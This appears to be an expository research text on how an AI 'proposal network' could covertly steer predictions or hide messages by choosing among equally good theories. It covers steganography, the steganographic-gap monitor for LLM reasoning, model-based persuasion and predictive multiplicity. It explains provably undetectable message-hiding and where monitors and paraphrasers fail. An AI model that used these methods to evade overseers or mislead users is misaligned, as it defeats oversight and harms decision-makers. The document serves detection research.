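| Choice between two theories, as in Barbarik | Detects if a trusted source supplies the theory and the network behaves consistently | Detects above a set tolerance if the network behaves consistently | Detects only if the tester merges wordings | Misses if the tester queries the sampler directly |

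## How hidden messages differ from hidden steering

A network that can choose freely among equally good theories could also use its choices to send a secret message. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking content, so that only the intended reader knows it is there, is called steganography. As with steering, every report looks fine on its own. But steganography and steering depend on different people and leave different traces, so a test that detects one can miss the other.

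### Sending a message by choosing among ordinary samples

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape while a warden reads everything they write to each other. If the warden notices a code, both go into solitary confinement. An encrypted letter would look suspicious, so Alice's letters have to look like ones she might have written anyway.

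Christian Cachin made this requirement precise with relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of ordinary content and $P_1$ the distribution of content that hides messages. In the form given by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, a system is $\varepsilon$-secure if

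$$D(P_1 \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_c P_1(c)\,\ln \frac{P_1(c)}{P_0(c)} \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the two distributions are identical, and no statistical test can distinguish them.

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, considered a warden with limited computing power. They proved that secure steganography exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist. The warden in this theory knows how ordinary content is distributed, how the hiding method works, and even which message Alice would hide. He lacks only the secret key that Alice and Bob share.

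The simplest method, from Hopper, von Ahn and Langford's 2009 journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, works by selection, and a proposal network could use it. Suppose the network and a distant receiver use a shared key to compute a label, 0 or 1, for every theory. Without the key, the labels look like coin flips, and they change with each report. To send a 1, the network draws a theory honestly and reports it if its label is 1. Otherwise, it draws again and reports the second theory whatever its label. If $p(T)$ is the honest probability of theory $T$, the probability of reporting $T$ is

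$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(T) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(T) = p(T)$$

The first term is the chance that the first draw is $T$ and has the right label. The second is the chance that the first draw has the wrong label and the second draw is $T$. The network therefore reports every theory exactly as often as an honest sampler would. With many theories to choose from, each report has the right label about three quarters of the time, so the network repeats each bit over several reports and the receiver takes a majority vote.

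These probabilities are exact if the labels are truly random. Hopper and colleagues prove that when the labels are computed from a key, any warden who could tell the reports from honest ones could also tell the labels from random ones. Good cryptography is supposed to prevent the latter.

### How many bits a choice of theory can carry

Suppose 1,024 theories fit the data equally well and have equal priors. The choice of one theory can carry at most $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits per report. A hundred reports could carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text.

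A network that knew the whole list could reach this limit. It would number the theories from 0 to 1,023, encrypt its message so that the bits looked random, and report the theory whose number matched the next ten bits. On average, each theory would appear once in 1,024 reports, as it should. Without encryption, patterns in ordinary text would make some theories appear too often.

If the theories should have unequal weights, the capacity falls. Hopper and colleagues show that a system that hides a fixed number of bits in each block risks detection if that number exceeds the min-entropy of the content. For a single report, the min-entropy is $-\log_2$ of the most likely theory's probability. If one theory should have half the weight and the other 1,023 should share the rest equally, the min-entropy is only 1 bit. A network that always sent ten bits would have to report the leading theory too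 rarely.

Longer blocks can carry more hidden bits per report on average. In *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems*, Ryabko and Ryabko describe a method whose rate approaches the Shannon entropy as blocks get longer. The entropy is the average of $-\log_2 p(T)$ over all the theories, about 6 bits per report in this example. The method works for independent samples even if nobody knows their distribution, and it leaves the altered content statistically indistinguishable from the original.

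Dedić, Itkis and colleagues prove in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that a sender who can only draw samples, without knowing their distribution, needs a number of draws proportional to $2^w$ to hide $w$ bits in each document. For ten bits, the sender needs at least about 190 draws per document when security and reliability are nearly perfect, and their own method uses about a thousand. The bound doesn't apply to a sender who knows the distribution completely, as a proposal network might for a short list of theories.

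### A reader who decodes and a user who believes

A hidden message has no effect unless its receiver can decode it and is willing to act on it. Steering doesn't need such a receiver. In the supplement example, it works if the health agency simply believes the predicted illness rate and approves the program.

Hidden messages and hidden steering can both work by selecting from honest draws. Hopper and colleagues' method for hiding messages selects by labels that have nothing to do with what the theories predict, so it doesn't shift the frequencies. A network that steers by reporting the most reassuring of several honest batches selects by prediction, so the frequencies shift.

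Steering can't avoid disturbing the frequencies, because any shift in the expected prediction for a question requires a minimum total variation distance from the honest mix. Combining this with Pinsker's inequality, which relates that distance to relative entropy, gives a limit in Cachin's terms. If the theories' predictions run from $\ell$ to $h$ and the relative entropy of one report is at most $\varepsilon$, the shift $d$ obeys

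$$|d| \;\le\; (h - \ell)\,\sqrt{\varepsilon / 2}$$

To lower the supplement prediction from 0.65 to 0.59, a network needs a relative entropy of at least 0.08 per report. Reporting the two theories in a 30/70 split instead of 50/50 gives 0.082, so the bound is nearly exact.

The total relative entropy of independent reports is the sum of their individual relative entropies. If a network had to keep the total over a hundred reports below 0.08 and biased each one equally, it could shift the supplement prediction by at most 0.006. But with the same two theories, it could send a hundred-bit encrypted message in those reports without adding any relative entropy.

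The limit applies to each question separately, and pooling questions can hide a violation. Suppose half the reports about every drug should name a harmful theory, but a network names one in 30% of reports about one company's drugs and 70% of reports about a rival's. If both companies' drugs come up equally often, the pooled share is 50%, even though the network has made one company look safer and the other more dangerous. A tester therefore has to hold fixed everything the network could respond to, including who is asking.

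### Detection with and without a known honest distribution

Testers who know the honest distribution have a good chance of detecting steering if they count how often the network reports each theory for a question. These counts may also reveal a clumsy message, such as one sent without encryption, but they can't reveal a perfectly secure one. Frequencies that match the honest distribution are evidence against steering on that question, but only weak evidence about whether the reports contain a message. If the frequencies don't match, the counts alone don't show whether the network is steering, sending a message, or badly trained.

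If testers don't know the honest distribution, counts alone can't establish that a network is hiding messages or steering. Ryabko and Ryabko showed that a sender can hide a message without knowing the distribution either. To detect steering, testers can still look for differences that no reasonable prior would justify. For example, they could change the manufacturer's name in a question and see whether the mix of theories changes. This would expose a network that favors one company's drugs, but not one that overstates every drug's safety equally.

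### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose a way to detect messages that large language models might hide in their reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. Their method doesn't need a reference distribution of ordinary reasoning. To collect a sample of ordinary reasoning, one would already have to know which texts hide nothing, which is what the test is supposed to find out. Ordinary reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so a reference taken from one model may not suit another.

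They also object that the classical approach can't detect perfectly secure messages even when the reference is known, and that many of its tests look for signs that somebody altered the content. Those tests fail if the sender only selects existing content whose natural features already spell out the message, as a network does when it sends messages through its choice of theory.

Their alternative starts from the use of a message. An auditor sets a task with known answers and gives the suspicious text to two parties. The Receiver may know the code. The Sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know it. Let $Z$ be the text, $X$ the other information available for the task, and $Y$ the right answer. For a party whose possible ways of answering form the set $\mathcal{V}$, let $U_{\mathcal{V}}$ be the best expected score that any of them achieves. The usable information in the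 text is the improvement it makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}} = U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z) - U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The steganographic gap is the Receiver's usable information minus the Sentinel's:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}$$

Dividing the gap by $I_{\text{rec}}$ normalizes it to a maximum of 1. If the score is accuracy, one well-chosen bit can produce a large gap, while a long message that doesn't help with the task produces none.

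Because current models have limited ability to hide information, Anwar and colleagues tested the measure mostly on codes they had planted. In one experiment, they trained models to track a coin through a series of flips. One model learned to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. The normalized gap was 0.92 against a Sentinel trained without codewords, which means the Sentinel got only 8% as much benefit from the reasoning. The gap was 0.29 against a Sentinel that knew "Sun" and "Moon", and about zero against an identical model. In a related test, the gap shrank when Sentinels had more time to reason, because they worked out the codewords more often.

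Another experiment tested whether rewording a text removes a hidden code. Models summarized loan applications, using one of six codes to reveal whether the applicant was English or Welsh. Two codes used formatting, two used wording or grammar, and two used meaning. One of the meaning-based codes interpreted an applicant's education and occupation favorably for one nationality and unfavorably for the other. The gap was between 27 and 52 percentage points for all six codes. A mild paraphraser fully removed only one code. A more aggressive one disrupted all four codes based on formatting, wording or grammar, but damaged the content of about 16% of summaries. After the aggressive rewording, the Receiver still made the right loan decision in 95% of cases with one meaning-based code and in all cases with the other. Choosing a different theory also changes a text's meaning, so a paraphraser that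 preserved each theory would preserve any message hidden in the choice, as well as any steering.

The gap depends on the task. With Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, the gap stayed near zero when the task was to solve a math problem, because the numbers remained readable. It rose sharply when the task was to find remarks about being tested, which the cipher had scrambled.

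Anwar and colleagues prove two incompleteness theorems, both assuming that the Receiver and Sentinel are equally good at using the openly readable part of the text. The first concerns missing context. Suppose $Y$ is a yes-or-no answer and $W$ is an unrelated random bit. The sender encrypts only whether $Y$ and $W$ match. Without $W$, even a Receiver who decrypts this learns nothing about $Y$, so the gap is zero. Once the Receiver and Sentinel also see $W$, the Receiver can work out $Y$ exactly, and the gap becomes positive provided the Sentinel couldn't already predict $Y$ perfectly. An audit run without $W$ can therefore miss a message that becomes useful only when $W$ is available in deployment.

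The second theorem is that for any finite list of auditing tasks, some message produces no gap on any of them but a positive gap on another task. The proof uses a message that hides a random bit unrelated to every task on the list. If the new task is to guess that bit, the Receiver is always right and the Sentinel is right half the time. Longer lists still help, because a message that evades detection must be useless for every task on the list.

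A gap can also appear without a hidden message, because a Sentinel that is less capable than the Receiver may make worse use of information that isn't hidden. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several Sentinels of different abilities.

### When nobody decodes anything

The gap doesn't detect ordinary steering, because it compares someone who can decode a text with someone who can't. Suppose an auditor treats the health agency as the Receiver and a second agency of equal ability as the Sentinel, and tests them on whether to approve the supplement program. Both agencies read a predicted illness rate of 0.59 and approve the program. Neither has an advantage, so the gap is zero. The incompleteness theorems don't explain this result, because they describe audits that omit a relevant task or piece of context, and here the auditor chose the right task.

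The measure doesn't capture the harm to the agencies either. Usable information is defined using the best score each party could achieve, and each party is free to ignore the text, so it can't be negative. Anwar and colleagues enforce this in their experiments by using the higher of the scores with and without the text. If steered reports lead both agencies to a worse decision than they would have made without the reports, the measure is zero for both.

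Anwar and colleagues make the network itself the Receiver when they study a model's reasoning, but doing so doesn't help here. The network may have information that it favors the reverse theory, but the data don't show which theory is true, so this information doesn't improve its predictions of what the program will do.

The closest case Anwar and colleagues measured is another loan experiment, in which the correct decisions depended on the applicant's nationality. They trained a model to write negative summaries of English applicants and positive summaries of Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality, and then to predict the decision from its own summary. The trained model and an untrained Sentinel both reached about 88% accuracy from the summaries. The Sentinel gained more from them, so the gap between the trained model's gain and the Sentinel's was negative. The researchers conclude that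 the code was public and therefore not steganographic under their definition. The slant improved accuracy here because the correct answers were biased too, whereas steering would make predictions worse. In both cases, though, every reader responds to the slant without needing a key.

A slant that readers can notice can also develop into a private code. Anwar and colleagues report that in earlier research on a similar task, a model first used tone that anyone could read. After much more training, it developed a code that gave it an advantage over an untrained auditor.

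One of the six planted codes shows that the gap can reveal misdirection if some reader knows to disregard the misleading content. Summaries for Welsh applicants included invented concerns, such as a missing credit history that the application had never asked for. The Receiver had learned to disregard these concerns, but the Sentinel's accuracy fell to 52%, compared with 68% on ordinary summaries, and the gap was 48 points. With steering, there may be no informed reader to compare with.

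One could still judge a text by its effect on decisions, comparing the agency's decision after the network's reports with its decision after honest ones. But this would require a source of honest reports, or at least an agreed prior from which to calculate them, which brings back the reference distribution that Anwar and colleagues set out to avoid. Scoring the decisions by their results would not require a reference distribution, but nobody knows the results of a program that has never run.

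## Persuasion by choosing among models that fit

Steering works when people believe the prediction that a set of theories supports. Economists have studied a human version of this problem, in which an adviser can't change the facts but can choose how to explain them. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) describe a persuader who offers a model of data the listener has already seen. The listener adopts the model if it fits the data better than their existing explanation.

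### When a listener adopts a model

The listener wants to know the state of the world, $\omega$, such as whether an investment fund is good, and has a prior $\mu_0(\omega)$ over the possible states. A model $m$ gives the probability $\pi_m(h \mid \omega)$ of the data $h$ in each state. Its fit is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the prior:

$$\Pr(h \mid m) = \sum_\omega \pi_m(h \mid \omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)$$

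The listener starts with a default model $d$ and switches to the persuader's model if

$$\Pr(h \mid m) \;\ge\; \Pr(h \mid d)$$

The listener then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as if the adopted model were certainly true. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the listener has no prior over models and can't invent new ones. The listener also doesn't account for the persuader having seen the data before choosing a model.

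In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially treats every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and assumes by default that the chance was the same for all five startups. Suppose this is true. The record then has a probability of 1/60, or about 1.7%, and the sixth startup has a 57% chance of success. A persuader argues that the entrepreneur's chance of success changed after the second failure, so only the three successes matter for predicting the sixth startup. Under this model, the failures have a probability of 1/3 and the successes 1/4, so the record has a probability of 1/12, or about 8.3%. The false model fits five times as well as the true one, so the investor adopts it and predicts an 80% chance of success.

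### How far beliefs can move

Bayes' rule limits what a persuader can achieve. If the listener adopts model $m$, their new belief in state $\omega$ is

$$\mu(\omega \mid h, m) = \frac{\pi_m(h \mid \omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{\Pr(h \mid m)} \;\le\; \frac{\mu_0(\omega)}{\Pr(h \mid d)}$$

The inequality holds because $\pi_m$ is at most 1 and the adopted model fits at least as well as the default. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also prove the converse, that if the listener will consider any model, the persuader can produce every belief that satisfies this limit in all states. In the startup example, the default's fit is 1/60, so the persuader can multiply the investor's belief in some states by 60. The persuader can raise the predicted chance of success to 99% by concentrating all belief on the top sixtieth of the possible chances.

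The better a model fits, the less it can change the listener's mind, because data that were almost certain to occur are weak evidence. In another example, an investor named Pat thinks that 20% of funds are good, and will invest in a fund if the probability that it is good reaches 50%. A broker offers Pat a fund that had high returns last year. Pat's default model is that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns. Under this model, the probability of high returns is 35%, and the probability that the fund is good is 3/7 (43%). If the broker claims that all good funds and no bad ones have high returns, Pat will reject the claim, because it lowers the probability of high returns to 20%. But the broker can claim that all good funds and 18.75% of bad ones have high returns, which keeps that probability at 35%. Pat then believes that the fund is good with probability 4/7 (57%), the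 highest the limit allows, and invests.

The broker's successful model fits exactly as well as Pat's default, since both give high returns a probability of 35%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that a single persuader can still produce every belief that was possible before, even if the listener considers only models that are observationally equivalent to the default. Such models give every possible record the same probability as the default does. For instance, the broker's rival could tell Pat that only bad funds take the gambles that lead to high returns, and that 43.75% of them succeed. This model also gives high returns a probability of 35%, but it implies that the fund is certainly bad. By choosing among models with the same fit, a persuader can move the probability that the fund is good to anywhere between 0 and 57%.

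Of the theory's results, this one is closest to the case of a proposal network that chooses within an equivalence class. It assumes that the listener accepts the persuader's model when it fits as well as the listener's default. A listener who kept the default in every tie would reject any rival that fits equally well, but someone who relies on a network for explanations may have no default.

A listener's suspicion can also break ties between models that fit equally well. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a listener who discounts the fit of any model that serves the persuader's interests. Any discount would make Pat reject a model that favors the broker and fits only as well as the default. If the discount were more than one eighth, the broker couldn't get Pat to invest by proposing any model. But a very suspicious listener also rejects accurate models that suit the persuader, and the method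 works only if the listener knows what the persuader wants.

### When knowing the truth helps

If the listener's default is the true model, the same limit applies, with the true model's fit in the denominator. Knowing the truth therefore helps most when the true model made the data likely, and helps little when the data are mostly random. For example, any particular sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a probability of 1/1,024. Suppose a listener thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the person tossing the coin can control how it lands. A persuader could claim that someone with this power would certainly produce the observed sequence and that nobody else could. This model's fit is 1/1,000, slightly better than the true model's 1/1,024, and a listener who adopts it becomes certain that the person controls the coin.

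More data can make persuasion harder or easier. Schwartzstein and Sunderam distinguish data with a fixed interpretation from data that the persuader can reinterpret. Enough data with a fixed interpretation will rule out any false conclusion. But the more data the persuader can reinterpret, the worse the default model is likely to fit, and the easier it is to offer one that fits better.

Jim Collins's management book *Good to Great* illustrates how later data can undermine a persuasive model. Collins selected 11 firms with 15 years of exceptional stock returns and looked for what had made them great. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare a model in which the firms' average return changed at the start of those 15 years with one in which it never changed. Over the 30 years that Collins studied, the first model was eight times as likely to explain the returns. After nearly 20 more years of returns,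 it was 25% less likely to explain them than the model without a change. Later data could distinguish these models because they predicted different future returns. No amount of passive observation can distinguish two theories that make the same predictions about everything observed that way.

### What competition between persuaders does

When several persuaders offer models, the listener adopts the one that fits best. This doesn't necessarily bring the listener closer to the truth, because the best-fitting model may be one under which the data were certain to occur in every state. Such a model has a perfect fit of 1 and gives the listener no reason to change their mind. Suppose one persuader wants the investor to be optimistic about the sixth startup and another wants them to be pessimistic. If the investor will consider any model, the only equilibrium prediction is the 50% the investor started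 with, even though the true model predicts 57%. Whenever the optimist offers a model that raises the prediction, the pessimist can win by claiming that the record was inevitable, and the optimist can defeat a pessimistic model the same way.

Someone who wants the investor to reach the right conclusion may therefore do better by presenting a false model. If they present the true model, an optimistic rival can get the investor to predict a 99% chance of success. But one false model leads to the same beliefs as the true one and fits the record 29 times as well. If they present that model instead, the rival can't raise the prediction above 76%.

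These results depend on some models fitting better than others. If all the competing models fit equally well, the outcome depends on how the listener breaks ties, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that this makes competition harder to analyze. Their results are therefore only weak evidence about whether rival proposal networks would correct one another.

A persuader can also do better by speaking to people separately. Suppose another investor, Oscar, thinks that 40% of funds are good and that 64% of funds have high returns, whether they are good or bad. The broker can persuade Pat and Oscar with different models, but no single model persuades both. The most favorable model that Oscar will accept leaves Pat thinking the fund has only a 38% chance of being good. A network that answers users privately could likewise give them different theories. The persuader may not need to see the data first.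 Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies a persuader who offers one or more models before knowing what the listener will observe. The listener then adopts the model that best fits the observations.

### Averaging instead of choosing

A Bayesian averager weights rival models instead of adopting the one that fits best. Schwartzstein and Sunderam analyze a listener who averages over the default model and any models that persuaders have offered. If the listener has no other reason to prefer one model over another, each model's weight is proportional to its fit.

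Averaging protects the listener when the default fits badly. In the startup example, the persuader's model gets five sixths of the weight, and the prediction is 76% instead of 80%. But averaging can make a listener easier to persuade when the default fits well. Pat rejected the broker's claim that high returns are a sure sign of a good fund because it fit worse than the default. If Pat averaged instead, the broker's model would get 36% of the weight, and the probability that the fund is good would rise to 64%. That is higher than the 57% the broker could reach when Pat adopted only the best-fitting model.

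An ideal Bayesian would have a prior over every possible model and would learn nothing from merely hearing about one of them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's averaging listener gives no weight to models that nobody has mentioned. Suppose Pat should give equal prior weight to three of the models described above: the default, the broker's successful model, and the rival's claim that only bad funds have high returns. All three fit equally well, so their weights remain equal, and the average probability that the fund is good is

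$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{3}{7} + \tfrac{4}{7} + 0\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Pat doesn't invest. If nobody mentions the rival's model, the average becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{7} + \tfrac{4}{7}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and Pat invests. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that a listener could give less weight to models that seem implausible once they hear them. This would help against far-fetched models, but it wouldn't supply a missing one. A system that averages only the theories its network proposes is in the same position as this listener.

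### Choosing which variables to disclose

*Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies a sender who tries to convince a receiver that one variable causes another. The sender knows the true causal graph and can't falsify data, but can choose which variables to disclose and which graph to propose for them. The receiver sees the complete joint distribution of the disclosed variables, so the sender can't exploit chance patterns in a small sample. A graph fits only if it implies exactly the independencies found in the data.

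A naive receiver accepts any graph that fits the data. If two variables are correlated, the sender can disclose just those two and claim that either one causes the other. This doesn't work if the variables are uncorrelated, because no graph with a causal link between them fits.

A sophisticated receiver believes that $x$ causes $y$ only if it does so in every graph that fits the disclosed variables. This means checking the whole Markov equivalence class instead of just the proposed graph. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that if $y$ causes $x$, no choice of variables can convince a sophisticated receiver that $x$ causes $y$.

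The sender can still deceive a sophisticated receiver if an undisclosed factor causes both variables. In one example, people with more ability and better social skills are more likely to get an MBA and also earn more, but the degree itself has no effect on earnings. Job experience also raises earnings and is unrelated to having an MBA. A business school discloses data on degrees, earnings and experience, but not on ability or social skills. In these data, degrees and experience are independent overall but become related once earnings are held fixed. The only graph over these three variables that fits is a v-structure, with arrows from both the degree and experience to earnings, so the receiver wrongly concludes that an MBA raises earnings.

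An employer who knows the truth will find it hard to correct this mistake. If the employer discloses only ability, degrees and earnings remain correlated among people of equal ability, because social skills affect both. To show that the degree has no effect, the employer must disclose every common cause, and there could be many. The business school needed only one extra variable to establish the false link. Burkovskaya and Starkov find that one or two well-chosen variables are often enough to establish a causal link, if suitable ones exist.

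The receiver is sophisticated in a limited sense, because they consider only graphs made up of disclosed variables. Someone who allowed for a hidden common cause of degrees and earnings would see that such a cause could produce the same pattern.

A proposal network could cause the same mistake by choosing which variables its theories include. Suppose frail people are more likely both to take the supplement and to fall ill, and the supplement has no effect. If the network's theories include an unrelated infection that causes the illness but omit frailty, the only graph that fits has the supplement causing the illness. That graph predicts an illness rate of 0.8 if everyone takes the supplement, although the true rate would be 0.5. Since only one graph fits these variables, a test of the network's sampling proportions would find nothing wrong.

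### Experiments on persuasion

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested Schwartzstein and Sunderam's ideas in an experiment with advisers and investors. Both saw whether a fictional company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that it had changed its CEO once and that its chance of success was constant under each CEO. The adviser told the investor when the change happened and what the chance of success was under each CEO. The investor then estimated the company's chance of success in the coming year. Some advisers had an incentive to make investors optimistic, others pessimistic, and others accurate. The investors didn't know which kind of adviser they had.

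An adviser could make a biased forecast believable by changing the rest of the story. In one illustration, the new CEO actually arrived in year 6, and the company's chance of success fell from 66% to 50%. An adviser who wanted the investor to be optimistic could say that the CEO arrived in year 3 and raised the chance from 33% to 72%. Advisers in the experiment did adjust their stories this way to improve the fit to the data. Investors whose advisers had an incentive to mislead them ended up further from the truth, even when they knew the adviser had no extra information.

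When investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the process that actually generated the data, they chose the adviser's story 49% of the time. Random guessing would give nearly the same figure, so this result alone doesn't show that fit persuaded them. But Barron and Fries also experimentally varied how well stories fit the data, and investors were less likely to believe a story that fit worse. Competition from a better-fitting story led advisers to make less biased forecasts. None of three measures intended to protect investors brought the average investor closer to the truth. In a follow-up registered as *Narrative Persuasion 3*, Barron and Fries (2025) planned to tell some investors about their advisers' incentives.

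People do better when the data clearly contradict one of the models. In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) had 414 people in a Zurich laboratory choose between two advisers. Each adviser recommended how much to invest, based on a different causal model linking the investment, its payoff and two other variables. Subjects could consult 18 charts of correlations in the true data, but the researchers didn't explain how to use them to test a model. In 14 of the rounds, one model was correct and the data contradicted the other.

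The average subject chose the correct model in 10 of these 14 rounds, compared with the 7 expected by chance. Ambuehl and Thysen estimate that about three fifths of subjects could use all the relevant correlations to reject a wrong model, though even these subjects sometimes chose at random. About a sixth didn't use the data in any consistent way. Tripling the stakes didn't improve performance. In four other rounds, the data contradicted both models. When one model had fewer contradictions with the data than the other, about 60% to 70% of subjects chose it.

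The evidence is mixed on whether people adopt one model or average several. Burkovskaya and Starkov cite an experiment by Aina and Schneider in which many subjects relied only on the best-fitting model. Ambuehl and Thysen cite another, by Kendall and Charles, in which subjects who heard two conflicting stories chose intermediate actions.

### When the data contradict none of the models

The skill that Ambuehl and Thysen found can't help people choose between Markov equivalent models, because such models imply the same independencies. They didn't test any such pairs, but suggest them for future research. The closest evidence comes from a second part of their experiment, in which they withheld the data and the structure of the models. Subjects knew that one of two models was correct and saw only what each implied about their earnings. In the high-stakes version, one choice paid about 72 Swiss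 francs if its model was correct and 18 if the other was. The other choice paid about 48 or 42.

About two thirds of subjects chose the safer option when the screen grouped predictions by model, as they would appear if an adviser presented them. More than nine tenths did when the screen grouped the possible payoffs by choice. Ambuehl and Thysen attribute much of the difference to confusion, since about a quarter of subjects in the first format also chose an option whose best and worst payoffs were both lower than the alternative's.

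If people behave the same way when they can see that two causal models fit equally well, their choice will depend on the outcomes the models predict and how someone presents them. A cautious health official who saw both supplement theories would probably reject the program, because the forward theory predicts that 80% of people would fall ill. But if a network showed the official only the reverse theory, the official would see a predicted illness rate of 50% with or without the program, and would have no reason to reject it out of caution.

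## How far equally good models disagree in practice

The two theories about the supplement disagree by 30 percentage points in an invented example, but researchers have measured how far equally good models disagree on real data. Some trained many models on the same records and compared their predictions, while others gave the same records to many analysts and compared their conclusions. The results indicate how much freedom a network could have to steer predictions by choosing among such models, although disagreement alone isn't evidence of steering.

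### Ambiguity and discrepancy

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many models can fit the same data about equally well and still explain it differently. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. The Rashomon set takes its name from this effect. If $\hat R(h)$ is the share of cases that model $h$ gets wrong, $h_0$ is the reference model and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, the set is

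$$S_\epsilon = \{\,h : \hat R(h) \le \hat R(h_0) + \epsilon\,\}$$

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures of disagreement for yes-or-no predictions about $n$ people. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one model in the set would change:

$$\alpha_\epsilon = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

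Here $x_i$ is what the models know about person $i$, and the bracket counts 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they don't. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that any single model in the set would change:

$$\delta_\epsilon = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

The discrepancy limits how many predictions someone can change if they have to use one model for everybody. A network that proposes new theories for each question can use a different model for each person, so it could change every prediction counted in the ambiguity. Ambiguity is therefore the better guide to what such a network could do.

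Marx and colleagues illustrate both measures with 100 people in four groups of 25, one for each combination of two yes-or-no features. Only people with exactly one of the features have a positive outcome. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three groups right. Four such classifiers each get 75 people right, but each is wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because everyone's prediction depends on the choice of classifier.

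Accuracy limits the discrepancy. Two yes-or-no predictions can differ only if one of them is wrong, so the models can't disagree more often than they err in total:

$$\delta_\epsilon \le 2\hat R(h_0) + \epsilon$$

The four classifiers reach this limit. If the best model were wrong only 1% of the time and the tolerance were one percentage point, no rival model could disagree with it on more than 3% of predictions. But the limit applies only to cases whose outcomes are known, so it doesn't restrict how much causal theories can disagree about untried actions.

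### Predicting who will reoffend

Marx and colleagues measured disagreement among models that predict whether people will commit another crime. One of their data sets, from ProPublica's investigation of the COMPAS risk tool, had 5,380 records. The best linear classifier was wrong about 32.7% of the people used to train it. Among classifiers at most one percentage point less accurate, one changed 17% of its predictions, well below the 66% that accuracy alone would allow. Across all these classifiers, 44% of people had a prediction that at least one classifier would change.

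Across eight data sets, the ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% at the same tolerance. In data on violent crime, it was 72.9% for African Americans but 37.2% for white people. Adding a criterion didn't necessarily narrow the choice to one model. When Marx and colleagues looked for COMPAS models with similar accuracy across racial groups, they found 102 that were within 1% of the best on this criterion too.

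These models are only approximately equivalent, so more data could distinguish them. The reference model had an error rate of 33.4% on the fifth of the COMPAS data reserved for testing, which covered roughly 1,080 people, and the rival that disagreed with it most had an error rate of 34.5%. The two made different predictions for about 160 people, and the reference model was correct for 12 more of them than the rival. If the models were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. With ten times as many people and the same error rates, it would do so less than 1% of the time. More passive data would not distinguish the two supplement theories in this way.

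A more recent study found less disagreement. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, examined RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they collected 78 simple scoring models with error rates within one percentage point of the lowest they found. When they tested these models on people released in 2019, two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people.

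Singh and Castillo prove a lower bound on how often models agree, given their average error rate. For 78 models that are wrong 30% of the time on average, the bound is only 57%. The actual models agreed more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people. They weighted the features very differently, but this rarely affected their predictions. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold, where a small change in the score can reverse a yes-or-no prediction. Ambiguity can therefore be high even if the models' estimates of risk differ only slightly.

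Unlike the COMPAS models, the Catalan models also had to ensure that progress in rehabilitation never raised a person's score and that error rates were similar across demographic groups. Singh and Castillo suggest that these requirements may have reduced disagreement. The search also returned only some of the models that qualified, so the full set might disagree more. An incomplete search can miss much of the disagreement. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 ordinary models to the COMPAS data, varying only the penalties on large weights, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with 44% and 17% from an exhaustive search.

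Singh and Castillo also tested a rule that gives each person the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models. Ordinary scoring models wrongly flagged 43% of the people who didn't reoffend and missed 17% of those who did. Under the lowest-score rule, these figures were 28% and 31%, so the share of people flagged as likely to reoffend fell from about 55% to 40%. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people who reoffend and people who don't, stayed at about 70%. Part of the change may come from the search for models with similar error rates across groups, which the ordinary models didn't go through. Singh and Castillo propose the rule openly, to give prisoners the benefit of the doubt, but a network that always preferred low-risk models would shift predictions the same way without disclosure.

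An averaging system gives a network less freedom than this rule does. Ambiguity counts a person even if only one model in a million disagrees with the reference, but that model would need about half the weight to reverse a majority vote. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes the conflict ratio, the share of models that make the less common prediction for a person. It ranges from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. If the ratio is 0.45, sampling that slightly favors the minority models could reverse the majority.

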